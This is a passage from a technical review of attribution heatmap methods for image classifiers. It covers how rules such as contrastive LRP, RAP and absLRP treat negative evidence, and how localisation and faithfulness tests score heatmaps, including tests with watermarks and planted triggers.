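| Region | Contribution to "cat" | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | −1 |
| Dog | −2 | 5 |
| Leash | 0 | 1 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 4 | 5 |

The dog is negative evidence for "cat", because removing it would raise the cat logit from 4 to 6. The leash raises the dog logit but doesn't affect the cat logit, and the wall affects neither. A signed map for "cat" can show the cat in red, the dog in blue, and the leash and wall blank. A positive-only map can at best show the cat in red and leave everything else blank, so the dog looks as irrelevant as the wall. With z-plus, whose maps hardly depend on the class, the dog may also be red.

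The leash does count as negative evidence for "cat" if the map explains the probability, because removing it lowers the dog logit to 4 and raises the probability of "cat" from 27% to 50%. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) defines signed attributions so that a negative value means removing the pixel makes the class more probable.

*Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI* (2022) warns against assuming that negative values in a heatmap count against the prediction, and gives a small example in which a strongly negative attribution makes a class more likely. The direct check is to remove the pixels with negative values. The class score should rise if they are negative evidence and stay the same if they are irrelevant.

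### Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Excitation backpropagation shares out relevance in the same way as z-plus. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, added a contrastive version that compares each class with its opposite. To explain "cat", it creates an imaginary "not-cat" output by reversing the signs of the cat output's weights. The contrastive map is

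C − C̄ = P₀ · (P₁ − P̄₁) · P₂ · … · Pₙ₋₁,

where P₀ selects the class, P₁ holds the shares at the last layer, P̄₁ holds the shares for the reversed weights, and the other matrices apply the usual positive-only rule.

Suppose the cat output receives +6 from an ear detector, +2 from a fur detector, −3 from a snout detector and −1 from a collar detector. The ear and fur get "cat" shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the snout and collar get "not-cat" shares of the same size. Subtracting the "not-cat" shares leaves the four detectors with 0.75, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.25. As the method passes these values down to the pixels, positive and negative amounts cancel wherever the detectors depend on the same features. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map picked out the elephant more clearly.

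At the last layer, these negative scores belong to units that lower the logit. The size of the scores is less informative, because the "not-cat" shares always add up to 1. If the snout and collar contributed only −0.03 and −0.01, they would still get −0.75 and −0.25. The alpha-beta rule has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues also set negative values in the finished map to zero, so their method uses negative evidence to sharpen the positive map but doesn't display that evidence.

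Contrastive LRP applies the same idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, define it as

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual),

where R is the map for the class and R_dual is a map for its opposite. One version builds the opposite by reversing the last layer's weights, as before. The other divides the class's score equally among all the other classes and propagates it from there.

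In the second version, even the negative values that the formula discards would not always be negative evidence. If a pixel scores 3 in the cat map and 5 in the map for the other classes, the difference is −2, although the pixel's score for "cat" is positive. The −2 only means that the pixel supports the other classes more than it supports "cat".

Gu and colleagues tested the positive peak of each map by replacing a 9 × 9 patch around it with average pixel values and measuring how much the class's activation fell. On VGG16, the average drop was 0.371 for ordinary LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation produced a larger drop, 0.448, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. This test can't be used to check negative evidence, because it only removes pixels near the highest score.

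Contrastive LRP separated zebras from elephants, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that its maps for similar classes remain similar. This fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that contrastive variants do not remove the underlying convergence.

A later method keeps the negative values and gives more weight to the strongest rivals. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?*, reproduced this method, which Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. For class t, the weighted contrast map is

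φᵗ − Σₛ αₛ · φˢ,

where φᵗ is the map for class t and the sum runs over the other classes. Each weight αₛ is the softmax probability of class s when class t is left out.

For most gradient-based methods, this is the same as explaining the probability instead of the logit, apart from a constant factor. The derivative of the probability pₜ is pₜ(1 − pₜ) with respect to its own logit and −pₜ·pₛ with respect to the logit of another class s. Dividing both by pₜ(1 − pₜ) gives 1 and −αₛ, the weights in the formula. In the two-class example, "dog" has a weight of 1, so the scores for the cat, dog, leash and wall are 7, −7, −1 and 0. The leash is now slightly blue, which is correct for a map of the probability.

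### Scoring unimportant content as negative

Relative attributing propagation (RAP) redefines negative scores to mean "irrelevant". In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) observed that when the alpha-beta rule separates positive and negative relevance, both tend to fall on the same object. Adding them cancels much of the relevance and leaves red and blue dots side by side. RAP therefore ranks units by the size of their influence, giving relevant units positive scores and irrelevant units negative ones.

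RAP starts by taking the absolute values of the contributions to the logit. A unit that strongly lowered the logit therefore gets a high positive score. In each later layer, the method works as follows:

1. It divides a unit's relevance among the inputs with positive contributions, as z-plus does.
2. It gives the inputs with negative contributions an additional positive amount. This amount is the unit's relevance multiplied by the negative share of all its contributions, measured in absolute size.
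3. It subtracts the same number from every active unit in the lower layer, so that the total relevance stays the same.

For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and four active inputs, which contribute +10, −9, −0.9 and 0. The first step gives the +10 input a score of 1. The absolute values of the contributions sum to 19.9, and the negative ones account for 9.9 of that, so the second step adds 0.497, divided between the −9 and −0.9 inputs. The third step subtracts 0.124 from each of the four scores.

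| Contribution | Basic rule | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 100 | 0.876 |
| −9 | −90 | 0.328 |
| −0.9 | −9 | −0.079 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.124 |

The large opposing scores are gone, which explains the cleaner map. But the input that lowered the unit's sum by 9 now has a positive score, and the input that contributed nothing has the lowest score. In the map for "cat", RAP would tend to colour the wall blue and the dog red. Nam and Lee themselves later left RAP out of a comparison in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (2022) because its maps don't distinguish between classes.

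RAP did well on measures that reward negative scores, shown in blue, in the background. One such measure divides attribution in the wrong place by attribution in the right place, and it counts negative scores outside the object's bounding box as right. On VGG-16, RAP scored 0.252 and alpha-2 beta-1 scored 0.616, where lower is better. This shows that RAP separates objects from backgrounds, but not that the background lowered the classifier's score for the object.

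Nam and Lee then developed the method they later named Attribution Equilibrium. It starts from a late convolutional layer and multiplies each activation by the average gradient of its feature map, much like Grad-CAM, but keeps negative values. At this stage, the dog can have a negative score for "cat" because the network's response to the dog lowers the cat logit.

The method then rescales the positive scores P and the negative scores N so that both have the same total size, and combines them as

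R = γ · P + N, with γ between 1 and 2.

The user chooses γ, so the balance of red and blue doesn't reflect how much negative evidence the image contains. If the positive scores add up to 6 and the negative scores to −2, rescaling makes the totals 8 and −8. If the positive scores still add up to 6 but the negative scores add up to only −0.1, the totals become 6.1 and −6.1, which multiplies the negative total by 61.

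The meaning of the negative scores changes further as the method propagates them to the pixels. The method distributes both signs using the absolute values of the weights. It also assigns negative relevance to inactive units, which contributed nothing to the output, and subtracts a constant from active units, which makes scores near zero negative. The dog and the wall may therefore both end up blue, and the reader can't tell which lowered the cat logit.

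The constant subtraction accounts for much of the improvement in localisation. Without this step or the extra relevance for active and inactive units, the highest-scoring pixel on VGG-16 fell on the object in 83.9% of cases. Adding the subtraction alone raised this to 87.2%, and adding the remaining steps did not change it. Nam and Lee also restored the most positive pixels to a blurred image and found that accuracy recovered faster than with other methods. Neither test measures whether the negative pixels lower the score.

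The journal version, *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium* (2025), still presents the treatment of inactive units as a way to identify less relevant content, such as the background.

### Relative absolute magnitude LRP

Relative absolute magnitude LRP (absLRP) combines a positive-only rule with a contrast between classes. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call RAP's constant subtraction arbitrary and replace it with a contrastive start. The explained class begins with a relevance of 1 and every other class with −1/N, where N is the number of classes. The rule is

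Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ⁺ / (|zⱼ| + ε)) · Rⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ⁺ is the positive part of input i's contribution to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to that unit, and ε prevents division by zero.

Z-plus divides by the sum of the positive contributions alone, which hides differences in their size. Vukadin and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose two inputs both equal 1. One hidden unit receives +2 from the first input and −1 from the second, while the other receives −5 and +6. Both hidden units output 1, and the network adds their outputs. Z-plus gives each input half the credit, but absLRP gives them 2 and 6, or 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling.

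The same example shows that absLRP can miss negative evidence. If the hidden units are ReLUs, setting the first input to zero changes their outputs to 0 and 6 and raises the network's output from 2 to 6. The first input was therefore lowering the score, but absLRP gives it a positive attribution. Gradient times input gives the two inputs −3 and 5, which at least has the right sign for the first.

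Negative scores in absLRP can come only from the other classes' starting relevance, because the rule never changes a sign. They mark content that supports other classes more than the explained one. The leash could therefore get a negative score in a map for "cat" even though it doesn't affect the cat logit. Something that lowered the cat logit without supporting another class would get no negative score. With 1,000 classes, each other class starts with only a thousandth of the explained class's relevance, even if it was nearly the top prediction. Weighted contrast would give such a close competitor most of the weight.

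To use absLRP on vision transformers, Vukadin and colleagues apply it to both multiplications in attention (queries by keys, and attention weights by values). They treat the layer normalisation means and variances and the softmax denominator as constants. This lets them assign relevance to individual pixels rather than only to patches.

Transformers add another problem with signs, because a unit's negative output can help the class. Suppose a unit receives +2 and −3, which sum to −1, and has a relevance of 1 because this negative output helped the class. AbsLRP gives a score of 2 to the first input, which made the output less negative, and nothing to the second, which made it negative. The generalised gamma rule of Achtibat and colleagues gives more relevance to the second input.

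Vukadin and colleagues evaluated the maps with their own score, which multiplies a measure of local consistency by a measure of whether the attribution falls on the right picture in a mosaic of four. The table gives results on ImageNet.

| Network | absLRP | Contrastive LRP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.272 | 0.120 | 0.207 |
| ResNet50 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.127 |
| ViT-Base | 0.075 | not tested | 0.047 |

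The difference between absLRP and contrastive LRP on ResNet50 was not statistically significant. On the transformer, absLRP did worse than several gradient-based methods at finding the right picture in the mosaic. Leaving out relevance through the queries and keys lowered absLRP's combined score from 0.075 to 0.064, while leaving out relevance through the values lowered it to 0.037. The score uses only the positive parts of the maps, so a method could reverse the order of its negative pixels and get the same score.

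### Testing whether negative scores have the right sign

In one test, Nam and colleagues removed pixels with negative scores from 10,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They set the pixels to zero, 100 at a time, starting with the lowest scores. With RAP's scores, removing 4,000 pixels hardly changed the accuracy of VGG-16 or ResNet-50, but accuracy fell rapidly with the other methods that give negative scores.

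The flat curve suggests that RAP's negative pixels were unimportant, which matches RAP's definition of negative. But the test couldn't have shown that they were negative evidence, because accuracy started at 100% and had no room to rise. Measuring the logit would have avoided this problem. Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that the distortion from removing pixels can itself lower accuracy.

The pattern of the removed pixels matters too. Nam and Lee removed the 4,000 highest-scoring pixels from a picture of a guenon, a kind of monkey. RAP and their own method each chose a cluster in the middle of the face, and removing it didn't change the prediction. Removing the scattered pixels chosen by LRP changed it to "stingray", and removing random pixels changed it to "shower cap". This is only one picture, but it shows how a scattered map could fail a removal test even if its signs were correct.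 A fairer test would compare the result with that of removing an equally scattered set of random pixels.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tests whether the sign of an attribution score matches the feature's effect on the prediction. It counts a violation when, for example, an image region has the largest positive score but suppresses the model's prediction. Existing faithfulness measures could not detect such errors. Methods that give scores of only one sign, such as raw attention weights, did worst, while gradient-based versions of attention had far fewer violations. The test used attention models, including one that answers questions about pictures, so the result doesn't directly rank positive-only rules for image classifiers.

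Eriksson and colleagues ran a closer test, using a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 bird species. They chose photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They then kept either the positive or the negative features in a map, blurred the rest, and measured the explained species' share of the combined probability of the top two. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM without its usual clipping.

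| Species explained | Share before blurring | Features kept | Ordinary map | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | Positive | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most likely | 0.712 | Negative | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second | 0.288 | Positive | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second | 0.288 | Negative | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With weighted contrast, removing the negative features raised the share of the most likely species from 0.712 to 0.858, as expected if those features were negative evidence. Removing the ordinary map's negative features had much less effect. For the second species, keeping only the ordinary map's negative features even raised its share from 0.288 to 0.402. Part of that rise may come from blurring, which can make the network less certain and push both shares towards 0.5.

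The measure favours weighted contrast because both compare classes. In a separate test on nine networks, Eriksson and colleagues changed the pixels in the direction given by each gradient map. Changes based on weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy, while those based on the ordinary gradient raised the logit. The ordinary map's signs may therefore be right for the logit even when they are wrong for the choice between two species. The bird maps also came from a convolutional layer and had far less detail than a pixel map, so their results don't show that individual negative pixels would pass the same test.

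In *IECLA*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2026) study which objects in a picture support or oppose the emotion that a classifier detects. They blur each object, measure the change in the emotion's probability, and subtract the average effect of changing reference areas of similar size and position. They then train a second model to predict the result, including its sign, from the intact picture.

On 7,278 test pictures with 53,180 marked regions, IECLA's predicted effects had a signed rank correlation of 0.509 with the measured effects, compared with 0.231 for the best of the other trained models. Predicting the sign alone remained difficult. IECLA's macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores across the possible signs, was 0.370 out of 1. Guo and colleagues left Grad-CAM and other non-negative heatmaps out of the sign tests because such maps can't represent opposing evidence.

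Subtracting the average makes these labels harder to interpret. If blurring a lamp lowers the emotion's probability by 0.02 and changing comparable areas lowers it by 0.05 on average, the lamp's label is −0.03. The lamp supported the emotion, but less than a typical area did, so the negative label wrongly suggests that removing the lamp would raise the probability.

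## Localisation: whether the heatmap falls on the object

Researchers often test a heatmap by checking whether it falls on the object, since many image datasets include hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Positive-only maps tend to do well on this test, partly because of how the usual measures treat negative scores.

### Scoring a heatmap against a box

The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel. A map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the object's box, or inside its mask (an outline that follows the object's shape). A method's accuracy is

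hits / (hits + misses).

A second measure uses the whole map. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, define the share of attribution inside the box as

μ = R_in / R_tot,

where R_in is the sum of the positive attribution inside the box and R_tot is the same sum for the whole image. Even a uniform map gives a large box a large share, so they also adjust for size:

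μ_w = μ · S_tot / S_in,

where S_in and S_tot are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers 10% of the image and receives 40% of the positive attribution, μ is 0.4 and μ_w is 4. A uniform map always has a μ_w of 1. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, call the size-adjusted share the lift.

Object size affects the pointing game just as strongly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and the heatmap's highest point fell inside the object's box in 89.0% of images. On brain scans, it fell inside the tumour in only 19.9%. But a random pixel would score about 44% on the photographs and 3% on the scans, because those are the average shares of the image that the boxes and tumours covered. Grad-CAM therefore scored about twice as high as chance on the photographs and about seven times as high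 on the scans.

The two measures can also rank methods differently. For gliomas, one of the three tumour types in the scans, a variant called Grad-CAM++ had a higher median lift than SVD-Fusion CAM (1.85 against 1.73), but the highest point of its heatmap fell inside the tumour less often (in 15.4% of scans against 23.6%).

A few extreme pixels can determine the share of the total score that falls inside the object's bounding box. Suppose one pixel inside the box scores 900 and 100 pixels outside it score 1 each. The share is 0.9, although nearly all the highlighted pixels are outside the box. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, found that the raw gradient came out best on ResNet-50 by this measure because of such extreme pixels. They preferred to count pixels. If the box contains n pixels, they take the n highest-scoring pixels in the image and calculate the fraction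 that lie in the box.

### Why a grid of images is a harder test

An edge detector can score well on all these measures. In a photograph of a bird against a plain sky, nearly all the edges belong to the bird, so a map of the edges falls almost entirely inside the box.

The grid test removes this advantage by tiling images of different classes into one picture and asking for the map of one class. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, give the score for sub-image xᵢ in an n × n grid as

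Lᵢ = Σ_{p in xᵢ} A⁺(p) / Σⱼ Σ_{p in xⱼ} A⁺(p),

where A⁺(p) is the positive attribution of pixel p and j runs over all n² sub-images. A perfect map scores 1. A uniform map scores 1/n², or 0.25 on a two-by-two grid.

An edge detector produces the same map for every class, so its four scores on a two-by-two grid add up to 1 and average exactly 0.25, even though busy pictures score higher than plain ones. The same is true of any attribution method that ignores the class.

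### The effect of discarding negative scores

Both the share inside a box and the grid score count only positive attribution. Suppose the object's pixels have scores of +6 and −2, and the background's have +5 and −5. The background adds nothing to the logit overall, yet the share inside the box is only 6/11, or about 0.55, because the measure counts the +5 and ignores the −5 that cancels it. A positive-only rule doesn't produce such opposing pairs, so it avoids this penalty.

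Signed maps also get no credit for correct negative evidence. If a picture shows a cat and a dog, a map for "cat" that marks the dog as negative evidence scores the same as one that leaves the dog blank.

Rao and colleagues blurred the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients before discarding negative values, so that nearby positive and negative scores could cancel. This greatly improved localisation on VGG19. With the widest filter, 257 pixels across on a 448-pixel grid, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM, which explains only the last part of the network. The scattered map therefore already contained the right location at a coarse scale. However, this filter is wider than a whole sub-image, so it leaves no pixel-level detail.

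Blurring gradient times input heatmaps did not help on ResNets or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that the batch normalisation layer centres its outputs around zero, which makes the signs of the contributions in the next layer close to random. They suggest that this also moves class information into the biases, which gradient times input leaves out.

### Mixed LRP rules on single photographs

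Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how well LRP localises objects when it uses the basic rule in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Until then, LRP users had judged this mixed recipe by eye. Some versions also use a "flat" rule in the first layer, which divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs.

They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet, an older and shallower network, on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs. Higher values are better in every column.

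| Rule | VOC, size-adjusted | VOC, plain share | ImageNet, size-adjusted | ImageNet, plain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, alpha-2 beta-1 and flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Mixed, z-plus | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Mixed, alpha-2 beta-1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Basic rule in all layers | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
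| Alpha-2 beta-1 in all layers | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Z-plus in all layers | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The mixed rules clearly perform best on VOC, but the ranking on ImageNet depends on whether scores are adjusted for object size. Guided backpropagation and both single alpha-beta rules have a higher plain share on ImageNet than the mixed z-plus recipe. The adjusted average gives small objects far more influence, because an object that covers 2% of the image can score up to 50 and one that covers half can score at most 2. Small objects are also a harder test of localisation. Among ImageNet objects that covered at most a quarter of the image, the mixed z-plus recipe had a plain share of 0.347, compared with 0.306 for z-plus alone.

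Z-plus alone did worse than the basic rule on VOC and better on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues suggest a reason for each result. VOC photographs often contain several classes, and z-plus tends to highlight every object. The ImageNet test used VGG-16, which is deeper than the CaffeNet used for VOC, so its gradients are more erratic, which hurts the basic rule. Both reasons are plausible, but the tests differ in both network and photographs, so they can't show how much each reason matters.

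When a single rule covered the whole network, alpha-2 beta-1 localised objects better than z-plus on both collections. It did so even though the measure counts only positive scores and alpha-2 beta-1 keeps some negative relevance, while z-plus keeps none.

### Grids with disconnected cells

Rao and colleagues built two-by-two grids from ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method. They tested the methods on VGG19 and ResNet152 at three depths: the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

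At the input, every backpropagation method except LRP gave noisy maps, with positive attribution nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. At the last layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from being applied only at the end of the network, where the task is easier. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the input, it highlighted edges in all four cells, and its median score was below that of a uniform map.

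LRP localised well at all three depths, but only with suitable rules. The main configuration used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.25 in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and the deep Taylor rule at the pixels. Rao and colleagues then replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and varied γ:

| γ in the convolutional layers | Localisation at the input |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.001 or 0.01 | Poor |
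| 0.1 or 0.25 | High |
| Infinite (z-plus) | High |

One proposed explanation for the high scores is that they come mostly from the last layer. The epsilon rule already places relevance in the right cell there, and a rule that suppresses negative contributions preserves the sign of that relevance as it passes down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap depends largely on the last layer and leaves out the negative contributions from the layers in between.

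This fits what Sixt and colleagues found for mixed rules on VGG-16, where the class affected which areas were bright but not the details inside them. The grid score measures only which cell is bright, so it can't detect that weakness.

A low grid score doesn't always mean the heatmap is wrong. When Rao and colleagues put two dogs of different breeds in one grid and covered parts of it, they found that both dogs affected the classifier's score for one of the breeds. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful, but it loses points for highlighting the dog of the other breed.

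Their stricter setting, DiFull, rules this out by passing each sub-image through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own classifier head, so the explained score depends on only one sub-image. The bottom-right cell shows the same class as the top-left, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

Grad-CAM failed this check and highlighted both cells. It gives each feature map a single weight, so a feature that matters in one cell is highlighted in the other too. The raw gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost perfect, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero. The test is lenient, though, since it doesn't examine where the attribution falls within the right cell.

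LRP also did well in DiFull, but Rao and colleagues showed that the z-plus rule isn't guaranteed to. They added two units that sum the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network's output stays the same for every image. Suppose the connected cell contributes 10 and the new units contribute 500 and −500. Z-plus drops the −500 and sends 500/510 of the relevance, or 98%, to cells that can't affect the output. Under the basic rule, the two units' relevances cancel when they reach the same pixels.

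A trained network is unlikely to contain such an exact pair, but networks do subtract distractors from one another, and z-plus makes the same kind of error there on a smaller scale.

### Localisation that survives small changes to the image

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, combined the grid test with a guarantee of stability. Their method works in four steps:

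1. Compute heatmaps for 100 copies of the image with random noise added.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it almost certainly has the same label in more than 75% of noisy copies.
4. Leave all other pixels without a label.

A theorem then guarantees that a certified label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than a radius R, which was 0.10 in the main tests. Changes of that size are too small to see. The certified grid score is the fraction of certified important pixels that lie in the right cell.

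Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 two-by-two grids per method. They conclude that LRP, RISE and Occlusion localise best. RISE hides random regions of the image many times and gives more credit to pixels that were visible when the class score was high. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how the output changes. On ResNet-18, all three scored almost perfectly when K was 10%.

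Some of the improvement at low K comes from how the score is calculated. At K = 50%, the map marks half the grid as important, but each cell covers only a quarter of the grid, so the score could not exceed 0.5 if the method certified every marked pixel.

The certified score can also be high when almost no pixels are certified. At the input, with R = 0.10, the raw gradient scored highest of the backpropagation methods, ahead of LRP, but close to 0% of its pixels received a certified label, far fewer than for LRP. At the last layer of ResNet-18, by contrast, the raw gradient and guided backpropagation produced nearly constant grid patterns, which were easy to certify but localised no better than chance.

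RISE did poorly in the grids of Rao and colleagues, probably because of the different scoring. If a map gives every pixel in the right cell a score of 1.2 and every other pixel 1.0, that cell's share of positive attribution is 1.2/4.2, or 0.29, barely above chance. But the top 10% of pixels all lie in the right cell, so a score based on ranks is perfect. Ranking also stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the score. Anani and colleagues report LRP as a single method, so their comparison doesn't show whether the basic rule would do as well as a positive-only one.

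### When the classifier uses the background

All these measures assume that the classifier's evidence lies on the object. If it doesn't, a faithful heatmap gets a low score. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues use localisation to assess the classifier instead. They divide the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, and take a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relies on context. A low share of relevance inside the box can therefore result from a poor heatmap or from a classifier that relies on context, and one needs separate evidence about the classifier to decide which.

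Before scoring their heatmaps, Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on the object. They replaced either the object's bounding box or the rest of the image with average pixel values. Covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the rest did, especially for small objects. This average result supports using boxes to compare methods over a whole collection, but the classifier may still rely on the background in some images.

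The brain scans may be an example. Gliomas and meningiomas, two types of tumour, cover similar areas (3.9% and 4.7% of the scan), but the median lift of SVD-Fusion CAM was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that meningiomas have sharp borders, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling. The classifier may use signs of the glioma that lie outside the mask, in which case a faithful map would score lower. The researchers did not test this directly, but one way to do so would be to cover the tissue around the tumour and measure the change in the classifier's score.

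### A watermark that may or may not predict the class

A heatmap can also fall on a conspicuous object for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to the training images in one of three ways:

- on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it predicted the class;
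- on half the images of each class, so that it predicted nothing;
- on no images at all.

For each setting, they trained networks from five random starts on five splits of the data. The table shows the networks' area under the ROC curve for separating dogs from cats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Watermark in training | Tested with predictive mark | Tested with balanced mark | Tested without mark |
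|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that networks trained with a predictive mark relied on it, because their performance fell sharply when the mark stopped predicting the class.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when a test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, in all three settings. Depending on the attribution method, the presence of the mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the mark had been predictive or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. The effect of training was in the expected direction but much too small to identify the networks that used the mark as a clue. An edge filter that had no access to the network also highlighted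 the watermark.

When Clark and colleagues coded bright pixels as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones, deconvolution and an LRP alpha-beta rule still highlighted the bright watermark, as an edge filter would. The LRP epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, now gave the watermark's area less attribution than when the watermark was absent. These two methods are sensitive to pixel values, so changing the encoding changes their heatmaps even though the picture looks the same.

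Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features in the test image drive attribution largely independently of the model. The evidence is less direct than it seems, because a watermark that predicts nothing can still affect the output. A network trained with the mark equally common in each class may respond to it and subtract it from the animal underneath. The mark also affected networks trained without it, whose scores fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when it appeared. A heatmap that highlights the mark may therefore be faithful to the model in both cases. Taking absolute values also removed the sign, which might have shown whether the mark counted as evidence for "dog".

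The result is still a serious warning for anyone who uses heatmaps to find bad shortcuts. A bright watermark in a heatmap doesn't show that the network learned to associate the watermark with a class.

### Planted triggers

With a planted trigger, the researcher knows what makes the network change its answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a small fraction of its training images. Four were visible patches of 64 × 64 pixels, placed at random in images of 224 × 224:

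| Patch | Works on | New answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |

The patches had blurred borders so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp outline. The other eight triggers were textures applied to the whole image or ordinary objects such as forks, which are less suited to a localisation test.

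Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with planted triggers, using images that contained a patch. They measured how well each heatmap correlated with the area the patch covered. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

The usual excuse for poor localisation is weaker here because the patch does change the answer, but a faithful map could still differ from the patch. The network may recognise the emoji from its eyes and mouth, in which case a faithful map would leave the rest of the patch dark. The green star works only on wallets, so the wallet is also part of the evidence, and a map that highlights both would correlate less well with the patch. A fairer target would be the set of pixels whose removal restores the original answer.

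Casper and colleagues point out that the test also made the task easier for attribution methods, because its images already contained the trigger. Someone checking an unfamiliar network would not know which images to look at, and a heatmap cannot highlight a trigger that isn't in the image.

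## Faithfulness: whether the heatmap matches what the classifier uses

A heatmap can fall exactly on the object and still misdescribe the classifier. Faithfulness, the match between the attribution and what the output depends on, has four parts:

- ranking, or whether the pixels with the highest scores matter most;
- size, or whether a pixel with twice the score has twice the effect;
- sign, or whether the pixels with negative scores lower the output;
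- class, or whether the map changes with the class in the way the evidence does.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.8 for "cat" and a blank image a score of 0.2. Region A adds 0.4 to the score, region B adds 0.3, region C has no effect and region D takes away 0.1. Here are four possible heatmaps:

| Heatmap | A | B | C | D | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | None |
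| Exaggerated | 9 | 0.3 | 0 | −5 | Sizes of A and D |
| Unsigned | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | Sign of D |
| Positive-only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | D looks irrelevant |

To check the fourth part, one would also need each method's map for another class.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test sorts the pixels by attribution, replaces them with a fill such as black, starting with the highest, and records the class score after each step. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the result for an image with N pixels as

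deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(image without its k highest-ranked pixels),

where f is the class score, usually a probability. A low average is good, because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts from the fill and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is good.

The table applies both tests to the four regions.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
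|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.775 |
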